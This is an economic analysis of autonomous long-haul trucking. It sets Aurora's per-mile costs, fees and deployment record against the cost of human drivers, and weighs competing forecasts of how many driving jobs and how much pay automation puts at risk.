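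The carrier earns $2.05 a mile in both cases, while its cost falls from $1.99 to $1.84. Weekly profit rises from $185 to $1,695. Most of the increase comes from the lower cost per mile, although Aurora presents it as a gain from running more miles. At the old profit of six cents a mile, the extra 5,000 miles add only about $300. The other $1,200 comes from the lower cost, assuming the carrier's customers do not demand a lower price.

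Actual mileage has been well below the eight-trip example. The trucks that Aurora runs for the carrier Werner average more than 4,000 miles a week, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), which converts this to a pace of over 225,000 miles a year. That is still about two and a half times ATRI's average. Yahoo Finance's *Aurora Innovation Touts 250K Incident-Free Driverless Miles, Targets 200+ Trucks in 2026* put the potential at more than 250,000 miles a year, against 100,000 to 125,000 for a truck with a driver. Aurora's 2026 investor documents describe the gain only as more than doubling utilisation. The company also expects just over 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each, which implies 200,000 miles per truck at around $2 a mile.

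Weather also limits mileage. Bad weather constrained Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. The company has since approved its system for rain, fog and heavy wind, but in mid-2026 it was still working on light snow.

### What a carrier buys instead of a driver

The sensors and computers are the most visible new cost. Aurora designed its second-generation kit to last a million miles and expects it to cost less than half as much as the first. High utilisation matters more for the kit than for the truck itself, because computers become obsolete. A kit that cost $100,000 (an invented figure) would add 10 cents a mile if it lasted a million miles. A truck driven 225,000 miles a year would cover that distance in about four and a half years. At 86,000 miles a year it would take nearly 12 years, and an owner who replaced the kit after five years would pay 23 cents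 a mile.

Remote assistance is the next cost. Specialists at a control centre help trucks that meet something they can't handle alone, and the cost depends on how many trucks each of them can look after:

remote assistance per mile = hourly cost of a specialist ÷ (speed × trucks per specialist)

If a specialist costs $55 an hour and the trucks average 55 miles an hour, one specialist per truck costs $1 a mile, about as much as a driver. The cost falls to 10 cents a mile with ten trucks per specialist and to 2 cents with 50. Carriers can get almost all of the possible saving with ten or twenty trucks per specialist, so they don't need one person to watch a hundred. Aurora expects to go from a few trucks per specialist to many during 2026 and 2027.

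On-site support works similarly. If sending a technician to a stranded truck costs $1,000, this support costs five cents a mile for a truck that needs it every 20,000 miles and a dollar a mile for one that needs it every 1,000 miles. An unreliable driverless truck can therefore cost more per mile than an ordinary one, even if its software is free.

Inspection and fuelling also need people. Aurora is testing a system in which the truck steers itself into the fuel island and truck-stop staff fill the tank. That labour adds a cost, though probably a small one per mile on a long trip.

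Fuel and insurance could become cheaper. Aurora puts the potential fuel saving at up to 32%, or about 15 cents a mile. This is the company's own upper limit, and human drivers could also use some of the methods, such as driving more slowly. ATRI found that fleets of more than 1,000 trucks paid 7.6 cents a mile in insurance premiums, another 5.4 cents in deductibles and self-insured losses, and 3.6 cents in litigation expenses. Fewer crashes would reduce all three. But ATRI observes that plaintiffs demand more from large fleets because those fleets are richer. The developer of a driving system may be an even more attractive defendant than a trucking company.

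### Aurora's two business models

Aurora currently sells what it calls Transportation as a Service. It owns the trucks, hauls the freight and charges for the whole job, so it pays for fuel, repairs, insurance and terminals. In Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer David Maday said revenue was over $2 a mile.

Aurora intends to switch mainly to Driver-as-a-Service from 2027. The carrier will own the truck and pay for fuel and maintenance, while Aurora supplies the driving system, remote assistance and on-site support for a fee per mile. Both the presentation and the earnings call give the fee as $0.85 or more per mile. It seems to have risen, since *Aurora Innovation at Canaccord Genuity Conference*, a report of a 2025 investor event, gave a range of $0.65 to $0.85.

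Hirschbach Motor Lines has signed a memorandum of understanding to own and operate 500 trucks on these terms, with deliveries due to begin in 2027. At 225,000 miles per truck and 85 cents a mile, Hirschbach would pay Aurora about $96 million a year.

It isn't clear whether the fee covers the sensors and computers. Aurora lists them among its own costs under Driver-as-a-Service, but says in a footnote that it expects to lease them and pass the cost through to the customer. If that cost is charged on top of the 85 cents, the carrier saves less.

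The fee is also the price Aurora charges, which can be much higher than what the system costs to run. Aurora compares the fee with the cost of a driver, which was $1.00 a mile in 2024 by ATRI's figures, and says it will support gross margins like those of software companies, which spend little to serve each additional customer. A carrier may therefore save only a little even if the cost of moving freight falls a great deal. The developer, which has years of research spending to recover, would keep the difference.

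### A human-driven mile and a driverless mile

The table compares ATRI's average costs with those of a plausible Driver-as-a-Service truck that runs twice as many miles. The comparison assumes that the truck can drive from the shipper's door to the receiver's.

| Cost per mile | Human-driven | Driverless | Assumption for the driverless truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or driving system | $1.028 | $0.850 | Aurora's lowest indicative fee, covering sensors, computers and support |
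| Truck and trailer | $0.404 | $0.333 | Half the cost depends on time; equipment costs 10% more because of backup brakes and steering |
| Repairs and tyres | $0.265 | $0.265 | No change |
| Insurance premiums | $0.106 | $0.106 | No change |
| Fuel, tolls and permits | $0.533 | $0.509 | 5% less fuel |
| Inspection and fuelling | in driver's pay | $0.050 | $25 of other people's work every 500 miles |
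| Total | $2.336 | $2.113 | |

The carrier saves about 22 cents a mile, or 9.5%. The first line accounts for 18 cents of that and the truck and trailer for seven, while the other changes roughly cancel out. The saving is large compared with the carrier's profit in Aurora's example, six cents a mile, but far smaller than the driver's 44% share of costs.

Most of the driverless column is guesswork, so it is worth changing the assumptions one at a time.

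| Change to one assumption | Carrier's saving per mile |
|---|---|
| None | $0.22 |
| Carrier also saves on recruiting, training and managing drivers | $0.37 |
| All of the truck and trailer cost depends on time | $0.33 |
| Truck runs no more miles than today | $0.11 |
| Fee, with any separate charge for sensors, comes to $1.00 | $0.07 |
| Human driver costs $0.77 a mile, not $1.03 | −$0.03 |
| Local drivers handle both ends of a 1,000-mile trip | $0.02 |
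| Local drivers handle both ends of a 500-mile trip | −$0.18 |
| Local drivers handle both ends of a 240-mile trip | −$0.61 |

The second row uses Aurora's estimate that carriers could save a further 15 cents a mile on recruitment, training, workers' compensation and driver management. Much of this spending is also labour income, since it pays recruiters, trainers and dispatchers.

A driverless truck would still save 11 cents a mile if it ran no more than trucks do today and Aurora charged the same fee.

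Local haulage reverses the saving on shorter trips. Many plans for driverless freight rely on transfer hubs, yards near the highway where a local driver hands the trailer over to a driverless truck and another collects it at the far end. Suppose each handover adds $100, about the cost of running an ordinary truck with a driver for an hour at 45 miles an hour and ATRI's average cost per mile. At a saving of 22 cents a mile, a trip must be about 900 miles long to recover the $200 for two handovers, while Dallas to Houston, where Aurora began, is about 240 miles.

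This helps explain why Aurora wants to drive all the way to its customers. It opened with a service between its own terminals but expects to earn most of its 2026 revenue on trips between customers' facilities. Trip length will matter wherever its trucks can't drive all the way. Aurora estimates that trips of over 1,000 miles make up 43% of the truck mileage on the network it hopes to serve by 2028, and trips of under 600 miles 40%.

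The comparison may also overstate the cost of the human driver. It uses ATRI's figure of $1.03 a mile, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' mean pay for drivers in the trucking industry, plus benefits at ATRI's ratio of benefits to pay, comes to only about $77,000 a year. At 100,000 miles a year, that is 77 cents a mile, which is less than Aurora's fee.

Aurora's Fort Worth–Phoenix example has the same problem. The driver in the example covers 3,000 miles a week and would cost the carrier $3,000 at a dollar a mile, of which roughly $2,400 would be wages. Average weekly pay in long-distance trucking passed $1,300 for the first time in early 2026, according to ATRI. Since most long-haul drivers are paid by the mile, someone with a route like this probably earns more than average, but probably not nearly twice as much. On the long routes where driverless trucks avoid the most rest time, the drivers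 they replace may also be the cheapest per mile. Faster delivery and extra capacity are stronger reasons for a carrier to use driverless trucks on those routes than saving the driver's pay.

### Transfer-hub simulations

Simulations of transfer-hub networks produce much more encouraging figures. A computer model assigns real or realistic loads to local drivers and driverless highway trucks in the cheapest way it can find, and the modellers compare the total with the cost of hauling everything conventionally. They report savings of 20% to 37%, assuming that driverless miles cost 25% to 40% less than ordinary ones.

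The output is clearly very close to the input. The saving for the whole network is roughly

S = s × a + e − h

Here a is the assumed discount on a driverless mile, s is the share of the original cost spent on miles that driverless trucks take over, e is the saving from fewer empty miles, and h is the added cost of the hubs and handovers. If a is 25%, cheaper miles alone can save at most 25%, even with no local drivers. To save 20%, either driverless trucks must take over miles that make up four-fifths of the original cost, or better scheduling must make up the difference.

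Scheduling can help lower the cost per mile. A driverless truck doesn't have to get a driver home, so it can take whichever load starts nearest, and a model that plans every trip at once will find good matches between trucks and loads. Some of the saving may therefore come from central planning, which a large carrier could also do to a lesser extent with human drivers. The saving also requires a network with enough freight at each hub, which a small carrier won't have.

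The simulations suggest that most of the cost of long-distance freight is on the highway, and that local haulage need not cancel out the saving if the discount is large. They cannot show how large the discount will be. If it is the 9.5% from the table above, and driverless trucks take over work that accounts for four-fifths of the cost, the total saving is under 8% before the cost of hubs.

Some of the gap between 9.5% and the modellers' 25% to 40% comes from the difference between what Aurora charges and what its system costs to run. If running the system costs half of the 85-cent fee, a driverless mile costs about $1.69, or 28% less than ATRI's average. If it costs 30% of the fee, the mile is 35% cheaper. The modellers' range is therefore a reasonable guess about the cost of mature technology, but a carrier paying Aurora's announced price would save about 9.5%.

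### What is running in 2026

A very small number of driverless trucks now carry commercial freight in the United States. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, describes the sector of the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects, with the first signs of life only in 2026.

Aurora began driverless service between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026). Aurora still counts those trips as driverless because the system does the driving, but a carrier saves no wages on a truck with a paid observer.

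In July 2026 Aurora launched trucks with nobody behind the wheel, using vehicles from another manufacturer, International. At the end of that month it was operating about 25 trucks, only a handful of them the new ones. Between its driverless launch in 2025 and the end of June 2026, it drove nearly 440,000 driverless miles with no collisions that it attributes to its system. That is an impressive start for the technology but a small amount of freight. Over about 14 months, it averages some 375,000 miles a year, which two trucks could cover at the pace Aurora reports for Werner.

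Aurora's second-quarter revenue was $2 million, part of it from trips that a human operator supervised. The direct cost of providing the service was $7 million, excluding share-based pay. These figures do not yet show that a driverless mile is cheaper, and no carrier will operate under the planned 85-cent fee before 2027.

Aurora's earlier targets give some idea of how reliable its current ones are. The targets in the first three rows come from its *2024 Analyst & Investor Day* (2024).

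| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Driverless launch in late 2024 | Launched in spring 2025; observers returned within weeks |
| New generation of hardware in 2025 | On the road in July 2026 |
| Gross profit in 2026 | Costs of $7 million against revenue of $2 million in the second quarter; Aurora now aims to break even on this measure as it leaves 2026 |
| More than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 (set in 2026) | About 25 trucks in late July; 20 to 25 of the new model planned for the end of September |

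Aurora tends to be months late, but it has delivered its main promise, a truck that drives on public highways with nobody at the wheel. The last target was steep because it left most of the growth to the final three months of the year. Roush, the engineering firm that fits the equipment, planned to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October, so it could equip enough trucks to meet the target if the ramp-up went smoothly. In October, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150% above the late-2026 level. If that level is the $80 million yearly rate, the forecast is about $200 million.

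Truck makers disagree about when to take people out of the cab. Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July 2026 that the company did not yet plan to do so. Volvo plans to start driverless operations with Aurora's system in the first quarter of 2027 and to have more than 300 such trucks by the end of that year. Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas by October 2026, presumably with people still aboard.

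Aurora also has competition. Kodiak, which started with driverless trucks that haul sand in the West Texas oilfields, has launched on the Dallas–Houston route as well. Waabi, a Canadian developer that also works with Volvo, missed its target of a driverless launch in 2025. A carrier that can choose between two or three working systems on the same highway will have much more power to bargain over the 85 cents.

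## How many driving jobs are exposed, and how fast

Driverless trucks have taken almost no work from drivers so far. By mid-2026, Aurora's trucks had driven in total about as many driverless miles as five average trucks cover in a year, and a paid observer rode in the cab for nearly all of those miles. Any figure for the jobs that automation could remove is therefore a forecast, and researchers made most of the well-known ones before Aurora's driverless service began.

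Forecasts of job losses differ widely. 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Self-Driving Trucks Will Take Over Truck Driving Jobs* (2018) reported an estimate of more than four million, which included bus and taxi drivers. The common figure of about two million counts every heavy-truck driver as replaceable. Viscelli's *Driverless?* (2018) put the number at 294,000. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a leaflet from a developer of driverless trucks, puts the number of long-haul drivers at about 400,000 and promises that automation will "augment and improve, not replace" the workforce.

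Much of the gap comes from counting local drivers as long-haul ones, but forecasters also disagree about which tasks trucks will take over. In 2019 the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that developers expected trucks to drive themselves on highways, which would reduce the number of long-haul drivers. Groups representing drivers expected an operator to stay aboard for difficult driving and other work, so the number of jobs would change much less. Fewer jobs are also exposed if the trucks can't run in snow.

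### Viscelli's 294,000 jobs

Steve Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed engineers, carriers and drivers, compared six ways of using driverless trucks, and judged the transfer-hub model the most likely. He then looked for carriers that could profit from it, meaning large firms whose drivers spend long stretches on the highway and do little else. That left drivers at truckload carriers with ordinary enclosed trailers ("dry vans") or refrigerated ones, and "linehaul" drivers, who run between the terminals of less-than-truckload and parcel companies.

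No dataset counts these drivers, so Viscelli worked from revenue:

jobs at risk = large carriers' revenue in a segment ÷ revenue per driver

The 86 largest dry-van carriers had revenue of $30.5 billion, at about $174,000 per driver, which gives 175,000 jobs. The same method gives 127,000 drivers at less-than-truckload carriers, of whom he assumed 40% drove linehaul. For parcels, he counted the tractors that UPS and FedEx seemed to use for linehaul and assumed one driver per tractor.

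| Type of job | Number | Average yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| At risk: truckload, dry van | 175,000 | $46,641 |
| At risk: truckload, refrigerated | 36,000 | $53,690 |
| At risk: less-than-truckload linehaul | 51,000 | $69,208 |
| At risk: parcel linehaul | 32,000 | $59,660 |
| Local: port drivers | 75,000 | $35,000 (employees), $28,783 (contractors) |
| Local: pickup and delivery in light trucks | 877,670 | $35,610 |

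The total could be too high or too low. Some of the dry-van drivers work regional routes that may be too short for hubs, and the proportion of linehaul drivers varies from about 20% to 45% between carriers. Viscelli also leaves out small carriers and private fleets. He doubts that many small carriers could afford the switch, but he expects them to cut drivers' wages to compete with driverless trucks. His figure of 294,000 covers jobs at the firms most likely to buy the technology, so the technology could harm more jobs than that.

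The 83,000 linehaul jobs are among the best in trucking, partly because many of the drivers belong to a union. These jobs account for 28% of the jobs at risk but, on Viscelli's figures, 35% of the pay.

Viscelli thinks new local jobs could outnumber the lost ones, but he expects them to be much worse. Drivers who shuttle trailers to a highway hub would do much the same work as drivers who shuttle containers to and from a port. In surveys, port drivers worked an average of 59 hours a week, and more than 80% were contractors, most of whom he believes should legally have been employees. But less-than-truckload carriers paid their own local drivers only about $9,600 a year less than their linehaul drivers, so the quality of the new jobs depends a good deal on who employs the hub drivers.

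The pay figures come from different years in the 2010s and are all now too low, but the gap remains. In 2025 light-truck drivers in the trucking industry earned a mean of $48,780, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth less than heavy-truck drivers.

### Non-driving tasks and highway hours

Gittleman and Monaco conclude that Level 4 automation will displace drivers but "will not come close to eliminating the need for all drivers" (quoted in Boing Boing, *Vast majority of truck-driving jobs are not under threat from automation*, 2019). They stress that drivers do more than drive, and they want any forecast to allow for this other work, for freight that moves from rail to road, and for the way the industry pays people. They estimated the number of long-haul drivers from a 2002 federal survey, already old when they used it, of how far trucks travelled from their base. Monaco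 told Fleet Owner that she could not say how many drivers would lose their jobs.

Driverless trucks would not remove all the work, because drivers also do inspections, paperwork and loading. But the number of jobs could still fall, because carriers can regroup these tasks. If ten drivers each spend a fifth of their time on them, two people at the terminals could do all of that work.

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Carnegie Mellon University counted drivers' hours instead of jobs because so many truckers are self-employed, according to Axios' *Automation could send long-haul truckers driving into the sunset* (2022). They took about 1.5 million truck shipments of more than 150 miles from a 2017 federal survey. They used routing software to divide each trip into highway driving and slower local driving, then calculated how many hours each part required.

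| Where and when driverless trucks can run (each row adds to the one above) | Long-haul operator-hours affected |
|---|---|
| Routes within and between sunny southern states | 10% |
| The rest of the country, April to September | Over half |
| All trips of more than 500 miles, all year | A further 33 percentage points |
| All highway driving | 94% |

The National Academies estimate that there are 425,000 long-haul drivers. If hours translate directly into jobs, about 42,500 of them are exposed in the first row and 400,000 in the last. Weather and region can therefore change the estimate almost tenfold, even when the definition of a long-haul driver stays the same.

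The 94% figure describes drivers' time away from home better than it describes their work, because the researchers counted the ten-hour rest breaks on long trips as highway hours and left out loading and waiting. On a 1,000-mile trip with 950 highway miles at 60 miles an hour and 50 local miles at 30, the highway part accounts for 94% of the driver's time with one rest break included and 90% without it. If the break is left out and the driver also spends five hours on loading, waiting and inspections, the highway share is 70%.

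### How the forecasts have held up

Viscelli set out what he called the most aggressive realistic timetable: driverless pilot programs by 2021, a few fleets in regular service in the Southwest by 2025, several thousand trucks by 2028, and driverless trucks replacing most long-haul truckload service between 2033 and 2043. Aurora had about 25 driverless trucks in July 2026, which puts the technology roughly five years behind that timetable. Driverless service did start in the Southwest, as he expected.

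His assumption about hubs looks weaker. Most of the experts he interviewed thought reliable driverless local driving was decades away, so he expected driverless trucks to travel directly between facilities only in limited cases. Aurora is already moving to trips between customers' facilities. Viscelli wrote that such direct service would have by far the largest negative effect on jobs, because it removes the long-haul driver without creating work for local drivers at either end. Many warehouses are within a few miles of a highway, so direct service may spread widely before driverless trucks can handle city streets.

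The 10% in the first row of the hours study was based on the assumption that trucks could run all year in the South. Bad weather often limited Aurora's trucks in Texas in 2025, so even that figure was too high for a first-generation service. But these limits now seem to be easing faster than the fleet is growing.

### Can cheaper freight create enough local jobs?

In 2018 Uber, which was then developing driverless trucks, used a simulation to argue that cheaper freight would create enough local work to increase the total number of driving jobs. This is the productivity effect from the task model. The mechanism is sound, but the amount of extra freight it requires is a problem.

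Suppose a share s of today's long-haul driver time stays with people after automation, and freight then grows by a factor G. Human work becomes s × G of what it was, so it recovers fully only when

G = 1/s

If s is 6%, as in the hours study, freight would have to grow nearly seventeenfold. If it is 30%, as in the trip with five hours of loading and waiting, freight would have to more than triple. *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2023), one of the transfer-hub simulations, offers a more favourable case, in which 100 driverless trucks cover about 2.6 million miles and local drivers about 875,000. If local trucks travel at half the speed of the driverless ones, people still do about 40% of the driving, measured in hours, and freight would need to grow about two and a half times.

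Higher demand for trucking is unlikely to offset most of the lost hours. The Michigan and Carnegie Mellon researchers calculated that even a 50% rise in demand would reduce the share of hours lost only from 94% to 89%. They thought a rise that large was unlikely because trucks already carry about 70% of US freight by weight. Uber's prediction could still seem to come true if online shopping keeps adding delivery jobs, but most of those jobs would have appeared without driverless trucks. The researchers interviewed only a few drivers, but nearly all of them found short trips at lower pay unattractive.

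### The Department of Transportation's model

The studies above examine trucking on its own. The US Department of Transportation commissioned a computable general equilibrium model to estimate the effect of automation on the whole economy. This kind of model is a large set of equations in which firms minimise costs, households spend their income, and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. The fullest account is *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy* (Taylor and Waschik, 2022).

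They start with 539,000 long-haul drivers and assume that automation can replace 80% of them, with the rest staying for work such as hazardous loads and border crossings. They also assume that a driverless truck costs an extra $100,000 at first and $50,000 later, uses 5% less fuel and needs 45% less capital for the same output. In their scenarios, adoption begins in 2021. Ten years later, 95% of firms have started adopting driverless trucks on the fast path, 60% on the medium path and 30% on the slow one. Once a firm starts, it replaces a ninth of its trucks each year with driverless ones, as the old ones wear out.

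By 2050 GDP is about 0.35% to 0.4% higher than it would have been without automation, or $72 billion to $84 billion in the 2018 economy. Welfare, which here means household consumption adjusted for deaths and medical costs from crashes, is $47 billion higher on the slow path and $63 billion on the fast one. Output in for-hire trucking rises by about 8%, while employment there falls by 17% to 20%. Rail output falls by about 10%. An earlier version of the study put the gain in annual earnings at $203 to $267 per US worker, according to FreightWaves' *DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks*.

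Total US employment is on average 36,000 to 48,000 jobs higher over the period. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (2021), a business association, published results from the same model showing a gain of about 2,400 jobs in California on the fast path. These gains come mainly from the investment boom, and they fade. Taylor and Waschik fix the labour supply in advance and let wages adjust until demand matches it, so the model could hardly produce lasting unemployment whatever happened to drivers.

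Layoffs in the model follow from simple arithmetic:

layoffs = fall in the number of drivers needed − drivers who leave anyway

Taylor and Waschik assume that 10.5% of drivers leave the occupation every year. Carriers can therefore shrink their workforce by that much each year just by not hiring, and they lay people off only if the number of drivers they need falls faster. Of the slow, medium and fast paths, only the fast one leads to layoffs, which last for five years from 2032 and peak at almost 10,000 a year.

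The layoffs come late because converting the same number of trucks removes a growing share of the remaining drivers. If all the trucks in a fleet of 100 have drivers, converting eight removes 8% of the drivers, a loss that normal departures can cover. Once only 44 trucks have drivers, converting another eight removes 18% of those who remain.

The timing is already out of date. In the fast path, about 17% of the long-haul fleet, or more than 100,000 trucks, runs without drivers by the end of 2026. If the path started in 2026 instead of 2021, the same layoffs would begin in about 2037.

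The estimated economic gains are probably too large as well. The 45% saving on capital comes from a McKinsey estimate of the total cost of owning a truck, which usually includes the driver's wages, and the model already counts those as a separate saving. Doubling a truck's mileage cuts its cost per mile by closer to 25%. The saving on capital accounts for a little under a third of the direct productivity gain, so correcting it would reduce the benefits but not eliminate them. The model also has no equivalent of Aurora's per-mile fee, about $191,000 a year for a busy truck. A carrier paying that fee could cut its prices far less than the model assumes, so freight would grow by less than 8%.

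### Would enough drivers leave on their own?

The reassuring result about layoffs depends heavily on the 10.5% annual rate at which drivers leave the occupation. That rate is about right for the present. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 237,600 openings a year for heavy-truck drivers between 2024 and 2034, about 96% of them to replace people who retire or change occupation, which implies that about 10% of drivers leave each year.

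Annual turnover at large truckload carriers was 95% in 2017, according to Viscelli. People often quote this much higher figure, but it includes drivers who moved to another carrier, so it is a poor measure of how many would leave trucking.

The problem with the 10.5% figure is that it depends on hiring. At one large carrier that Viscelli cites, half of more than 5,000 new hires left within about 27 weeks, and 90% of the hires had no experience. A 2010 truck-stop survey of drivers with at least a year of experience found that they had averaged more than 16 years in long-haul work. Much of the turnover therefore seems to come from newcomers who try the job and dislike it.

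Suppose that of every 100 drivers, 20 are newcomers, and that eight of the newcomers and 2.5 of the other 80 leave within the year (these numbers are invented). Total turnover is then 10.5%. If carriers stop hiring because driverless trucks are coming, they soon run out of newcomers and turnover falls to about 3%, but Taylor and Waschik keep it at 10.5% throughout.

Their figures imply that over 250,000 human long-haul drivers would remain when layoffs peak on the fast path. If 5% of drivers left each year instead of 10.5%, peak layoffs would rise from about 10,000 a year to about 25,000. At 3%, there would probably be layoffs on the medium path too. Retirement limits how far turnover can fall, since almost half of the drivers in the 2010 survey were 50 or older.

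Taylor and Waschik also argue that short-haul trucking, with nearly 138,000 vacancies a year from turnover, could absorb everyone laid off. Even 25,000 laid-off drivers would fill fewer than a fifth of those vacancies, so mass unemployment among truckers looks unlikely at this pace. But the vacancies may be far from where drivers live, and many pay less than long-haul work. Drivers who keep their jobs can also lose income, because a carrier that pays by the mile can give its best routes to driverless trucks and leave its drivers with fewer miles.

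### From miles to jobs

A driverless truck that runs 250,000 miles a year does the work of about 2.9 average trucks, based on ATRI's average of 85,991 miles. This ratio is a high estimate, because 250,000 miles is Aurora's most optimistic figure for its own trucks. ATRI's average also includes trucks on shorter routes, so it is lower than what long-haul drivers cover.

| Driverless truck's yearly miles | Yearly miles of the driver it replaces | Drivers replaced per truck | Trucks needed to replace 294,000 drivers |
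|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 85,991 | 2.9 | 101,000 |
| 225,000 | 100,000 | 2.25 | 131,000 |
| 200,000 | 125,000 | 1.6 | 184,000 |

Aurora's target of 200 trucks would therefore do the work of 320 to 580 drivers. If Roush equipped 1,000 trucks a year, its planned capacity, replacing 294,000 drivers would take at least a century. That rate is a poor guide to the long run because truck makers can build far more. Taylor and Waschik report US sales of about 200,000 new heavy tractors a year, so the whole driverless fleet could be built in a year or less if the driving systems were ready and carriers wanted them. The pace depends on the software, the supply of sensors and the routes where developers trust their trucks to run alone.

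The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of heavy-truck drivers to grow by 89,300, or 4%, between 2024 and 2034, as people buy more goods. About 31,000 driverless trucks at the high ratio would cancel that growth. Nearly all the job openings in such projections come from drivers leaving, although Torc cites an earlier version, with over 240,000 openings a year, as evidence that demand for drivers will rise.

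The number of exposed driving jobs is small relative to the whole economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Employment Projections*, 2026) projects that the United States will add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, twenty times the 294,000 driving jobs that Viscelli estimates are exposed.

### The pay at stake

The wages involved are each count multiplied by $61,540, the average earnings of heavy-truck drivers in the trucking industry in 2025. The last row instead uses $59,710, the average for the occupation as a whole.

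| Drivers counted | Number | Wages per year |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the National Academies' long-haul drivers (southern routes only) | 42,500 | $2.6bn |
| Viscelli's jobs at large carriers | 294,000 | $18.1bn |
| 80% of Taylor and Waschik's long-haul drivers | 431,000 | $26.5bn |
| All heavy-truck drivers in the trucking industry | 900,880 | $55.4bn |
| All heavy-truck drivers employed in any industry | 2,062,040 | $123.1bn |

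Benefits would add about a quarter to these sums, but $18 billion is still a reasonable central figure for what highway automation puts at risk. The $55 billion figure is too high because it includes local drivers.

Driverless trucks cannot change the national labour share much by themselves. US employers paid about $10.8 trillion in wages in 2025, based on employment and average pay in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and the $18 billion is about a sixth of 1% of that. National income, which also includes benefits and capital income, is well over $20 trillion. If all of the $18 billion became capital income, labour's share of national income would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The $55 billion is less than 0.3% of national income. The $18 billion is a larger share of the trucking industry's value added, at about 7%.

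### Vacancies or workers?

Developers often reply that their trucks will fill jobs nobody wants. The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, has warned of a driver shortage almost continually since at least 2005. According to 24/7 Wall St., it forecast in 2017 that the shortage would reach 175,000 drivers by 2025. Axios put the 2021 shortage at a record 80,000.

The forecast for 2025 proved wrong because carriers were short of freight that year. Until the spring of 2026, trucking employment had been lower than a year earlier in every month since April 2023, according to FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs up year over year for first time since 2023*. The industry had about 1.47 million employees in October 2026, including non-drivers.

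Viscelli argues that carriers have a retention problem, not a shortage of people. When he wrote, more than ten million Americans held a commercial driving licence, and about three million trucks required one. Turnover was 95% at large truckload carriers but only 7% at less-than-truckload carriers, which paid far better and offered more regular work. If the country lacked people able and willing to drive trucks, the better employers should have struggled too. This is strong evidence that truckload carriers could find drivers by paying more, though this would make freight more expensive.

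The market did tighten in 2026. The federal government restricted commercial licences for foreign drivers, which reduces the supply of drivers at any wage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of trucking prices rose about 6% between July and September and 10% between July and October. But average hourly pay for the industry's non-managerial workers rose only 0.4% from July to September. Fuel costs may explain part of the price rise, pay often follows prices with a delay, and the latest figures are preliminary. Still, carriers facing a desperate shortage would normally have raised wages more.

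A driverless truck that fills a vacant job does not take away anyone's current wages. If the job is vacant because a foreign driver lost a licence, the new rule put that driver out of work, and the truck only makes it less likely that someone else will be hired. But other drivers still lose out, because a shortage of drivers would eventually force carriers to raise pay. If a shortage would have raised the pay of 425,000 long-haul drivers by 5%, and driverless trucks prevent it, those drivers miss out on about $1.3 billion a year, even if none of them are laid off.

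Trucks also last longer than driver shortages. A carrier that buys driverless trucks in a tight market will still own them when freight demand falls, and will then have to decide whether to park those trucks or the ones with drivers.

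## What displaced drivers lose

Highway automation puts about $18 billion a year of drivers' wages at risk, but the drivers would lose much less than that, because most of them would find other work. A displaced driver's loss is roughly

loss = (trucking pay − next-best pay) × years affected + next-best pay × years out of work

A displaced driver's next-best pay is what they could earn in the best job still open to them. A long-haul driver who moves from heavy trucks, at the trucking industry's average pay of $61,540, to light trucks, at the industry's average of $48,780, loses $12,760 a year, or 21%.

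If all 294,000 drivers in Viscelli's estimate made that move, they would lose about $3.8 billion a year in total. The other $14 billion or so would disappear from long-haul payrolls, but the drivers would earn a similar sum in other jobs.

### The parts of a driver's pay

Some of the $12,760 compensates drivers for hardship, such as nights away from home, broken sleep and the risk of a crash. A driver who moves to local work loses this pay but also escapes the hardship. To take an invented figure, suppose a driver would give up $8,000 a year to sleep at home. The move would then leave the driver only $4,760 a year worse off.

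That remainder is partly a return on skill and partly worker rent, meaning pay above what a worker would need to prefer this job to the next best one. Economists usually distinguish the two because skilled workers' high pay reflects what they can produce. The distinction matters less to drivers who move to parcel vans, because they lose both.

| Part of pay | Yearly amount | What happens to it after displacement |
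|---|---|---|
| Next-best pay | $48,780 | Lost only while the driver is out of work |
| Compensation for hardship | $8,000 | Lost, but the hardship ends too |
| Worker rent and specialised skill | $4,760 | A real loss |

The split varies by driver. A carrier must pay enough to attract the last driver it needs, who may hate being away. Someone who enjoys long-haul work would do it for less, so much of that person's $8,000 is also rent. People who dislike the work tend to quit early, so the drivers who have stayed for decades probably have the most to lose.

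### Does automation target the best jobs?

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs with high rents. A rent can come from a union contract or from an employer paying extra so that workers fear losing the job. A firm deciding whether to automate compares the machine's cost with the whole wage, including the rent, so if two jobs are equally easy to automate, it will automate the one with the higher rent first.

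Replacing a driver can make the economy poorer even though the carrier saves money. Suppose a driver earns $80,000 a year and could earn $55,000 in an equally pleasant job, while a driving system costs $70,000 a year. The carrier saves $10,000 by switching, but the driver loses $25,000. The system uses $70,000 of resources to free a worker who produces only $55,000 elsewhere. If the driver's wage had contained no rent, the carrier would have paid $55,000 and would not have bought the system.

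Acemoglu and Restrepo test the argument on the 500 groups of US workers from their earlier wage comparisons. They assume that workers near the bottom of each group's pay range earn no rents, so wages there reflect only the ordinary effect of lower demand for labour. A larger fall higher in the range suggests lost rents. For every ten percentage points of a group's work that automation took over, wages at the 30th percentile fell by about 15% relative to other groups. The group's average wage fell by almost four percentage points more, with the largest losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles. This implies that the automated jobs had paid about 37% more than the workers' alternatives, or 28% after an adjustment for working conditions.

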